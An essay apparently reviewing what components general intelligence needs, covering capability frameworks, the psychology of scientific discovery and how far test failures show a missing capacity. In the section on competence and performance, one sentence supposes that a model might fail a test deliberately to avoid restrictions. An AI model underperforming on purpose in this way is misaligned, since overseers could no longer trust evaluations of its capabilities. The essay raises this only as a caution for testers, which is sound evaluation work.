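| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Using a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or teaching | Learning by watching someone else |
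| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning; suppressing a habit |
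| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions in particular domains | Devising hypotheses and experiments |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Working out what someone else believes |

Burnell and colleagues, citing Marr, define the faculties by what a system can do rather than how it does it. To assess memory, for instance, an evaluator would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those mechanisms may be specific to humans.

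Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks that test each faculty. An independent party should check the tasks, which should vary in format and difficulty and stay private so that the answers cannot appear in the training data. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they build a cognitive profile that shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

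The protocol tests the whole system, including any built-in tools, because people use the model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with this, for example that a test of historical knowledge measures searching rather than memory if the system can search the internet. They would at least give the human participants the same tools.

They hypothesise that the ten faculties capture the key capabilities that a highly general and capable system needs. A system with a significant weakness in at least one of them, they write, probably cannot do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Under this claim, such a system could still do most tasks and be generally intelligent, as a blind person is.

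They also think it is possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems, and that these systems will have capacities that people lack. They call for empirical work on how each faculty relates to practical tasks. Most of the tests needed for that work did not exist in March 2026. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) name the five faculties where the shortage was worst (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and invite the public to compete for prizes by designing tests for them.

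Another problem with the profiles is their cut-off for weakness. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the human median on one or more faculties as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". If people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the average for human ability tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Scores with these correlations can be modelled by giving each faculty its own random number and subtracting a random number shared by all ten, with all eleven drawn independently from the same bell curve. All ten scores are then above the median exactly when the shared number is the smallest of the eleven. By this standard, ten people in eleven would have a significant cognitive weakness. A score slightly below the median therefore cannot explain why a system is unable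 to do things that most people can do, and the framework needs a lower cut-off before anyone can test its claim about necessity.

### Measuring intelligence without a list

Some researchers define intelligence without naming any components. In 2007, Shane Legg, who is also an author of the DeepMind framework, and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They called it universal intelligence and gave a formula:

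Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Σ sums the products over all computable environments whose total reward stays within that scale.

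The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Improving from 0.4 to 0.9 in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to an agent's measured intelligence as making the same improvement in 1,024 of the more complex ones.

Memory and reasoning do not appear in the formula, so a component raises an agent's score only by helping it earn reward. The task with the two lights, for example, would reward keeping a record. The measure does not require any single component for an agent to have some intelligence, or set a score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Hutter also said that there were practical problems with turning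 the measure into a test.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had encountered before. A bridge player who picks up whist in an evening may have shown less intelligence than a beginner who needs a week, because the bridge player already knew about tricks and trumps. Under this definition, learning is necessary for intelligence, and any other component counts only if it helps the system learn more efficiently.

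### Is human intelligence general?

Most of the lists assume that people are generally intelligent and then divide human intelligence into components. The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects that assumption. He called human generality "simply an illusion" on a podcast in late 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

The following February, LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range for all possible tasks because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. Some animals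 can find their way by echoes, which people cannot do well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the podcast by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

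Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true of every physical system. For example, writing out an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^100 bits, or about 10^30, which is far more than any computer can store. If failing to cover all possible problems makes people specialised, then every machine anyone could build is specialised too.

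Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite fault of setting too low a standard. A cheap computer with unlimited memory could run any program, and it is not intelligent. Being able to run a program is also different from finding the right one through experience. His point about chess and aircraft is stronger evidence of breadth, since people do well at many tasks that none of their distant ancestors faced. Carlsen's losses to computers show the limits of human skill at chess, but not how many kinds of task people can learn.

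The dispute over whether the human set of components is sufficient is about which tasks general intelligence must cover. The human set is sufficient for the work that people actually do, though a different set might be too, but no list copied from people could be sufficient for everything computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which in their summary means that no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. But the theorem's usual form weights all problems equally, and Legg and Hutter's formula does not. A system could also use most of its energy on the environments with the most weight. And a perfect score does not have to be achievable, because Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale on which a system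 can score low.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns, and they reject any checklist of fixed competencies because the number of possible skills is unlimited. This is a good objection to a list of skills such as chess and plumbing, but it has less force against a list of capacities, since one capacity, such as memory, serves countless skills. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect fast learning to benefit from specialised modules and from a world model, which a system uses internally to predict the results of its actions.

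### Where the lists agree

The table compares four of the lists, including the first twelve of Newell's 1980 criteria. Only learning and stored knowledge are separate items in all four. Emotion appears only as a proposed addition to the Common Model, and development and evolution appear only among Newell's criteria. Many of the other differences are in how the lists classify a capacity. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count understanding other minds as part of reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues make social cognition a separate faculty. Agreement among the lists is weak evidence that a component is necessary, because all four take humans as their model.

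| Component | Newell | Common Model | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new things | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Stored knowledge | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Perception | — | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Working memory | — | Own item | Own item | Part of executive functions |
| Reasoning | Part of using symbols | Product of the cycle | Own item | Own item |
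| Language | Own item | — | Own item | Part of perception and generation |
| Knowledge of oneself | Own item | Proposed addition | — | Own item |
| Speed | Own item | — | Own item | Measured separately |
| Physical action | — | Own item | Left out on purpose | Part of generation |
| Social understanding | — | — | Part of reasoning | Own item |
| Mathematics | — | — | Own item | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
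| Attention | — | Part of controlling perception | — | Own item |
| Emotion | — | Proposed addition | — | — |
| Development and evolution | Own items | — | — | — |

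## What expert scientists do when they reason

The lists so far describe minds in general. Researchers have also studied which capacities people use in one demanding kind of work, scientific discovery. Some have recorded biologists' weekly meetings, some have given students small discoveries to make, and others have written programs that rediscover known laws. Their results bear on whether science needs any special component or only those that people already use for everyday problems.

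### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

Herbert Simon, who proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Newell, said that scientists make discoveries with the same basic mental mechanisms that people use to solve other problems (quoted in Dunbar and Klahr, 1988, *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*).

On this account, solving a problem means searching a space of possibilities. A thief could open a combination lock by trying every combination, but if he knows the owner's birthday, he will try that first. Simon and his colleagues call such rules of thumb heuristics. Scientists search much larger spaces. Even with good heuristics, they reach the goal only after "many halts, turnings, and back-trackings", as Simon, Langley and Bradshaw wrote in a 1981 passage that *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* quotes.

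Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Simon built a program called BACON that searches for formulas to fit numerical data. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that its heuristics included looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Three rules of this kind are enough to reach Kepler's third law, which links a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round once (its period, P):

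- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.
- If a quantity is the same in every case, report it as a law.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the six planets Kepler knew. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
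| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the first step is to divide D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply them, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply those two. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, and the search finds it without any knowledge of planets or gravity.

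But people had already done much of the work. They had chosen to look at the planets' distances and periods rather than, say, their colour and brightness. They had also supplied the measurements and asked whether a formula connects them. Even the distances depend on a theory, because astronomers had to assume that the planets go round the Sun to work out how far they are from it. The programmers also knew the law beforehand, so they could choose heuristics that would find it. King rightly claims only that BACON gave a computational account of part of the discovery process, in restricted domains. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, likewise class it with the models that cover only generating and evaluating hypotheses.

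DENDRAL, a program that chemists and computer scientists at Stanford began in 1965, matched experts at one part of science. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, contain the same nine atoms joined in different ways, so they break up differently. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated the ones that did not match.

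King attributes DENDRAL's success to both its search and the chemical knowledge people had written into it. A second program, Meta-DENDRAL, could learn from examples how to form rules for interpreting spectra. Neither program decided which molecules were worth studying. A system can therefore be excellent at proposing and eliminating hypotheses within one field while people or other machines do everything else.

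### Searching for experiments as well as hypotheses

BACON received its data, but scientists usually have to produce their own. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar kept Simon's idea of search but described scientists as searching two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Scientists use a hypothesis to help them choose an experiment, then use the outcome to help them choose which hypothesis to consider next.

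Klahr and Dunbar studied this with BigTrak, a six-wheeled toy tank with a keypad on top. The user enters up to sixteen instructions, such as "forward 5" or "fire 2", and the tank carries them out in order. The researchers taught 20 undergraduates, all with some programming experience, to use every key except one marked RPT. They told the students that it was a repeat key that took a number, then asked them to think aloud while finding out how it worked.

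RPT followed by a number N makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once. No student began with this rule. Seventeen assumed N was the number of repetitions, a sensible guess because the numbers after most other keys work that way. The table shows what four possible rules predict for two programs. Each letter stands for a different instruction.

| Possible rule | A, then RPT 1 | A, B, C, then RPT 2 |
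|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last N instructions once (correct) | A A | A B C B C |
| Repeat the whole program N times | A A | A B C A B C A B C |
| Repeat the last instruction N times | A A | A B C C C |
| Repeat the whole program once, whatever N is | A A | A B C A B C |

All four rules predict the same behaviour for the first program, so running it would not help to tell them apart, even though it looks like a simple place to start. The second program would help, because each rule predicts a different behaviour for it. Choosing which experiment to run therefore requires reasoning too.

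Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule within the 45 minutes allowed, taking about 20 minutes and running 18 programs on average. The students worked in two ways. Thirteen, whom Klahr and Dunbar call Experimenters, tried a few hypotheses and then ran about six experiments each without stating a hypothesis, changing N or the length of the program to see what would happen. Eventually they ran a program like the second one in the table and saw the rule in the result. The other seven, the Theorists, noticed that the tank sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program. They reasoned that N must determine what the tank repeats, and searched their memories for a rule of that type. On average, Theorists took 11 minutes and ran 9 experiments, while Experimenters took 24 minutes and ran 18.

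Klahr and Dunbar then asked ten other students to list ways the key might work before they used it. Five listed the correct rule, so people can reach it without any experimental results. The other five found it only after running an informative experiment. Since all ten succeeded in the end, thinking of the right kind of rule in advance was useful but not necessary for this task.

### Drawing the right conclusion from a result

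Children did much worse. Dunbar and Klahr gave the same task to 22 children aged 8 to 11 who had had 45 hours of programming lessons. Only two found the rule, although fourteen said they were certain they had.

The children ran the most informative type of program as often as the adults did, so poor experiments don't explain this failure. These programs, with at least three instructions and an N greater than one but less than the number of instructions, made up 17% of each group's total. The children drew different conclusions from the results than the adults did. Three of them saw the tank repeat the last two instructions after RPT 2 and concluded that RPT always repeats the last two instructions, N times. This rule let them keep their original idea that N counts repetitions, which none of the 20 unsuccessful children ever gave up. Children tended to accept a hypothesis that fitted the latest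 result without checking it against earlier ones. When they knew that earlier results contradicted it, they said the tank "usually" worked the way they thought.

So the ability to produce informative results was not enough, but Dunbar and Klahr could not tell exactly what was missing. The children may not have known that they had to take earlier results into account, or may not have remembered those results. They may also have known too little about programming to think of any other role for N.

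Educated adults can also stop testing too soon. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people usually guess "even numbers that go up by two" and propose something like 10-12-14, which fits both rules. Only six people announced the correct rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

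Many psychologists have taken such results as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that much of this behaviour is better understood as a positive test strategy, trying cases one expects to fit. Such a case can still prove a guess wrong. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two and stay below 20", someone who held the usual guess and proposed 20-22-24 would have discovered the mistake. In the real task, every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so a person has to try a set the guess excludes, such as 1-2-3, to discover the mistake. Someone who fails the task may therefore still be able to test hypotheses, since the same strategy works well on other problems.

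### Knowing which features of a problem matter

BACON's users told it which quantities to consider, and the BigTrak students could see all the keys. Scientists have to decide for themselves what is relevant, and expertise greatly affects how they decide.

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups that they would solve in similar ways. Nobody could use pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them. The experts and novices made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but on different grounds. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight experts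 instead paired two problems that involved different objects but could both be solved using conservation of energy. The experts took longer over their first sort, averaging 45 seconds per problem while the novices averaged 30.

For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the relevant laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in their final question but needed different laws. One novice sorted entirely by appearance, labelling two problems about momentum "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy. A professor's groups matched the researchers' classification by law for all but one problem. A fourth-year student sorted partly by law but separated problems that involved different objects.

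Only a few people took part in these studies, and the contrast may be less sharp in general. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with three introductory classes and got different results from Chi and colleagues. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they report that each class had over a hundred students and describe sorting by principle as only one of several indicators of expertise.

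Neither set of studies shows that sorting problems by principle causes people to solve them well. Learning to solve problems might equally teach people to sort them that way. The studies also used textbook problems with known solutions, but seeing past the surface of a problem is probably important for discovery too. Schunn and Klahr add two spaces to the original two, one of ways to represent data and one of experimental paradigms (general types of experiment). For instance, a chemist who plots a reaction's speed against temperature has chosen a way to represent the data before proposing any formula.

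### Analogies and models

Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university to find out what scientists do outside experiments like these. In *How scientists think*, he says he recorded their weekly meetings because scientists thought aloud there without his prompting, and because they often forgot afterwards how an idea had developed.

In 16 meetings, he and his coders counted 99 analogies, cases where a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. Forty were within a single organism, 57 were to another organism, and only two reached outside biology. One of those two compared a chance result in a laboratory procedure to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Scientists used both to explain something to colleagues, and neither produced a new hypothesis. Popular stories of discovery, by contrast, favour remote comparisons,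 such as the one between an atom and the solar system.

People in psychology experiments have great difficulty thinking of a useful analogy outside the problem in front of them. But when the biologists found a gene of unknown function, they could search a computer database for genes with similar sequences in other organisms. If a gene in a malaria parasite resembled a clam gene whose function was known, it might have the same function. Thirty-one of the 57 analogies to other organisms came from such genetic similarities. The scientists still had to judge whether the comparison held, but they didn't have to find it in their own memories.

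The two things compared in an analogy have to be alike in relevant ways. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, report that scientists often based their analogies on shared structure, whereas many participants in memory experiments relied on superficial likeness. The physics experts in the sorting study similarly grouped problems by physical law and ignored surface features such as springs and slopes.

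The philosopher and cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian argues that models are central to conceptual change, the replacement of a field's basic concepts. In *Why/How to Study Scientific Thinking*, she draws on historical research in physics and observation of bioengineering laboratories. A model can be a mental picture, a drawing or a physical device, as long as a person can manipulate it to find out what would happen. James Clerk Maxwell used one in his work on electromagnetism in the early 1860s. He pictured space as full of tiny spinning cells, with small wheels between them that allowed neighbouring cells to spin in the same direction. He did not believe the wheels were real, but he found relations between electricity and magnetism by working out how the machinery would behave. When he made the cells elastic, they could carry waves at roughly the speed of light.

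A formula such as D³/P² summarises measurements that already exist, while a model like Maxwell's can suggest effects that nobody has measured. This is a good reason to include model building among the capacities for science. But historical cases show only how particular people made their discoveries, not whether someone could have reached the same equations without a model.

### Surprises and criticism

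The biologists often got results they did not expect. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker studied four meetings in one laboratory, at which scientists reported experiments with 70 conditions. The results were as predicted in 22 conditions and unexpected in 18, and the scientists had made no prediction for the other 30. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected results and 23 about the expected ones, or about ten per unexpected result and one per expected result. Ten of the 18 unexpected results contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses.

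This looks very different from what the children did with BigTrak. In *How Scientists Reason*, a master's thesis based on data from an immunology laboratory, Baker (1994) points out that people doing science-like tasks in psychology experiments often ignore findings that contradict their hypotheses. Dunbar thinks scientists learn to do better partly because surprises are so common in their work. The scientists did ignore some surprising results, typically early in a project when the result contradicted only a minor assumption needed to make the experiment work.

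Ignoring a contrary result can be the right decision. Schunn and Klahr (2000), in *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery*, quote Francis Crick recalling James Watson's view that no good model ever accounted for all the facts, since some of the data were bound to be misleading or wrong. A scientist who dropped a hypothesis after every contrary result would soon have none left. Scientists therefore have to judge how much to trust their evidence, which the people in Wason's study never had to do because his answers were always correct.

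Colleagues do some of this weighing. At one meeting about HIV, a scientist drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings, and the other members of the laboratory narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar also found that 30% of this laboratory's inferences combined premises from more than one person, and 12% involved more than two people.

Dunbar recorded a laboratory meeting in which the group changed a basic concept. A researcher had studied two types of immune cell in hamsters, one that caused disease in the heart and one that caused disease in the joints. Everyone had assumed that each type went only to the place where it caused disease, but he found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two types had in common that would let them into the heart. The researcher drew on a colleague's earlier experiments to suggest a shared chemical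 feature, and others took the argument further. By the end of the meeting, they had concluded that one mechanism lets a cell into an organ and a different one starts the disease. Until then, they had assumed that a single mechanism did both. They then applied the new account to a similar human disease.

One week after the discovery, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how it had happened. The researcher never mentioned the analogies made on the spot or his colleagues' part in the discovery. Lists of scientific capacities based on scientists' memoirs may therefore leave out the contributions of other people.

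### Which of these capacities are indispensable?

Dunbar lists four activities in *How Scientists Build Models*: reasoning by analogy, attending to unexpected findings, designing experiments and reasoning as a group. Together, the accounts suggest eight candidate capacities. The accounts seldom state that discovery would be impossible without a particular capacity, so the second column of the table names the account that gives each capacity the most important role.

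| Capacity | Account | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Dunbar; King | The successful laboratories took on difficult, risky problems | Dunbar had no unsuccessful laboratories for comparison |
| Generating hypotheses | Simon; Klahr and Dunbar | DENDRAL succeeded by proposing structures and eliminating them | Someone else can supply the candidates |
| Designing tests | Klahr and Dunbar | Only some BigTrak programs could separate the possible rules | Existing data may be enough, as with Kepler's law |
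| Weighing evidence | Klahr and Dunbar | Children ran informative experiments and still failed | The children may have lacked knowledge instead |
| Revising beliefs | Klahr and Dunbar | No adult began with the right rule, yet 19 of 20 found it | A system could wait for all the results before forming a belief |
| Building models and analogies | Nersessian; Dunbar | Maxwell's wheels; 99 analogies in 16 meetings | Simple arithmetic rules reach Kepler's law without any |
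| Monitoring one's own reasoning | Kuhn and colleagues, as Dunbar and Klahr report | Twelve of 22 children were certain of a wrong rule | Colleagues can do the checking |
| Taking criticism | Dunbar | Colleagues changed 7 of 11 conclusions | The BigTrak students succeeded alone |

Most of this evidence shows only that people use a capacity, not that they need it. Dunbar, for instance, could count the analogies in a meeting, but he couldn't observe how the same meeting would have gone without them. The BigTrak comparison of children with adults comes closer to testing what happens when a capacity is missing, but the two groups differed in so many ways that the gap in their performance can't be attributed to any single capacity.

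The case for weighing evidence is stronger because it also follows from the task. Someone who has only ever entered A and then RPT 1 has seen behaviour that all four rules predict, so they can't tell which rule is correct. They could guess correctly, but to find the rule reliably, whichever one the toy's designers have chosen, a system needs results that distinguish between the rules, and those results must affect its answer. As with the two lights, this is true of both brains and computers.

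The same argument doesn't show that designing tests is necessary, because informative results can come by accident or from someone else's records. It also doesn't show that a separate ability to revise beliefs is necessary. BACON searches a complete table of data and draws no conclusion until it finds a constant. A scientist whose results arrive over several years can hardly work like that, since each experiment depends on what the earlier ones seemed to show. So long projects in practice require revising beliefs, even if analyzing a fixed set of data does not.

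Choosing a question is necessary by definition if doing science includes deciding what to study, but not if it only means answering questions that someone else has set. Dunbar thought that their choice of topic set his scientists apart. They used the same kinds of reasoning in routine work as in their most original moments, but they took on risky problems that had few ready-made methods. King lists recognising important questions, rather than merely manageable ones, among the things people still do better than machines. Both views are informed opinions, not based on measurements of how well anyone chooses questions.

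Dunbar's conclusion about reasoning supports Simon's view that discovery draws on ordinary mental processes. If so, the eight capacities don't need to be added to the previous section's lists of components. A person who weighs evidence uses memory, reasoning and background knowledge, just as the Common Model produces reasoning from modules that do other things. A machine that failed to weigh evidence might lack memory, reasoning or background knowledge, or it might have all three and combine them badly.

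### One scientist or a whole laboratory?

One person can supply everything needed to solve a small problem, as the BigTrak students did once someone had given them the question. In the laboratories that Dunbar observed, people divided the work. A junior scientist ran the experiments, colleagues questioned the conclusions, and the senior scientist set the direction of research. They also relied on the gene database for part of the search for analogies, so some of the group's capacities were outside people's heads. Deciding whether to count the database as part of the scientist is much like deciding whether to count a harness as part of a model.

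This division of labour can hide what an individual lacks. If a researcher clings to poor hypotheses but her colleagues always challenge them, her laboratory may publish sound conclusions for years, and her weakness will appear only when she works alone. As with the navigator's landmarks, the effect of losing one source of a capacity depends on which other sources are available.

Some scientific reasoning can't simply be divided among the members of a group. In the hamster case, one person knew where the cells had gone, and another had done experiments that suggested how they got there. Neither finding explained anything until someone combined them. A group, unlike a scientist working alone, therefore needs its members to share their results in a form the others can use.

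In many experiments, groups asked to produce new ideas have done no better than individuals. Dunbar suggested that this is because the participants were usually strangers working on arbitrary problems, whereas members of a laboratory share goals and background knowledge but each know something the others don't. He predicted that future experiments would find groups of that kind more creative than individuals.

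Nearly everyone Dunbar studied was a trained scientist who could propose hypotheses, design tests and weigh evidence to some degree. His recordings show such people correcting and adding to one another's reasoning, but they don't show whether a group could make discoveries if each member had only one of the eight capacities.

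## How far a system's failures show that a capacity is missing

Dunbar and Klahr watched children run informative experiments on the BigTrak tank and still miss the rule, but they could not tell which capacity the children lacked. The same difficulty arises whenever someone infers a gap in a mind or a machine from a poor result. The inference goes like this:

- The task needs the component.
- The system failed the task.
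- Nothing else explains the failure.
- So the system lacks the component.

A system's failure on a task shows that it lacks a particular component if the task needs that component and nothing else explains the failure. Failures are easy to record, but those two conditions are much harder to establish.

### Does the task need the component?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four components that the games test: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report the foundation wrote before releasing the games, made the stronger claim that AI systems would need new capabilities to succeed,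 including exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition.

In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested an untrained program on six preview games. The program maps the states it has reached and the actions that led to them, and uses the map to decide what to try next. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on leading language models, and came third on the private leaderboard. Because the program stores what it has seen, its success isn't evidence against the need for memory. But thorough search was enough to solve more than half the levels, so a language model that fails one of those levels may still be able to work out the rules.

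The full benchmark makes thorough search less rewarding. If a person needs h actions for a level and the system takes a, the system's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for the level. To score well, it must finish about as efficiently as a person, so trying everything no longer works. Whether the same game requires a model of its rules therefore depends on what counts as success.

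### What counts as a failure

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The score is this low mostly because the model didn't finish levels, rather than because it finished them slowly and lost points on the steep scale. The foundation stops each attempt at a level after about five times the human number of actions, so any level a model finishes earns at least about 4% (one fifth, squared). Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones, and an average of 0.50% means that the levels the model finished made up at most about an eighth of the total weight.

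The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look lower, but some testers did get stuck, and nobody would conclude that they have no capacity to explore or plan. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A score of 0.50% is still very low compared with 48%.

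### Competence and performance

A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know that the word is "swam". In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge despite limited memory and attention. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines rarely use it, although it is essential to psychologists who study infants and animals.

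Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity. Firestone concludes that they do know about gravity and that poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. In other cases, the failure remains after researchers remove a possible obstacle. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

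Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. In one case, image classifiers confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot output "grey bars on a swirl". When people had to choose from the same list, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

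In another case, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph but did far worse when the patch shrank slightly, while the machines' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers inferred that people rely on discrete features and the machines do not. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When a second team chose patches by testing the machines, the machines' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

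Nine image networks of a common type learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone accepts that the networks were missing something, because they had only two possible answers and blurred vision could not explain the result.

Some of these corrections prove less than others because they involve retraining, which changes what the system can do. Image networks often label a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant, and researchers got them to answer "cat" by training them on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the object. This shows that such a network can learn to identify objects by shape, but not that the original network could already do so.

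"Performance" can also become an excuse for any failure. Someone could always suggest, for example, that Nim had bad teachers. The distinction is useful only when the person who invokes it names a specific obstacle that others can remove before testing again.

When a language model has a capacity but fails to show it, the cause is usually the wording of the request, the time allowed for reasoning, the tools or the harness. A model might also fail deliberately, for instance if a high score would bring restrictions, so testers need some reason to think it was doing its best.

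### How much one failure shows

Bayes' theorem can be used to measure the effect of elicitation. Suppose a tester initially thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack a component. Suppose also that systems without the component fail the task 95% of the time, while systems with it still fail 30% of the time, for example because of a confusing prompt. Out of 1,000 such systems, 500 have the component.

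| | Failures among the 500 without it | Failures among the 500 with it | Chance that a failing system lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 475 | 150 | 475/625 = 76% |
| Better elicitation | 475 | 25 | 475/500 = 95% |

Better elicitation cuts the failure rate of systems that have the component from 30% to 5%. A system may give an equally wrong answer with or without it, but a failure under better elicitation has fewer explanations other than a missing component.

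The result also depends on how often systems can do the task without the component and on the starting estimate of how many lack it. If half of the systems without the component can find another way to do the task, an ordinary failure raises the chance that it is missing only to 250/400, or about 63%. If only 100 of 1,000 systems lack the component, then 95 systems without it and 270 with it will fail, so a failing system still probably has it.

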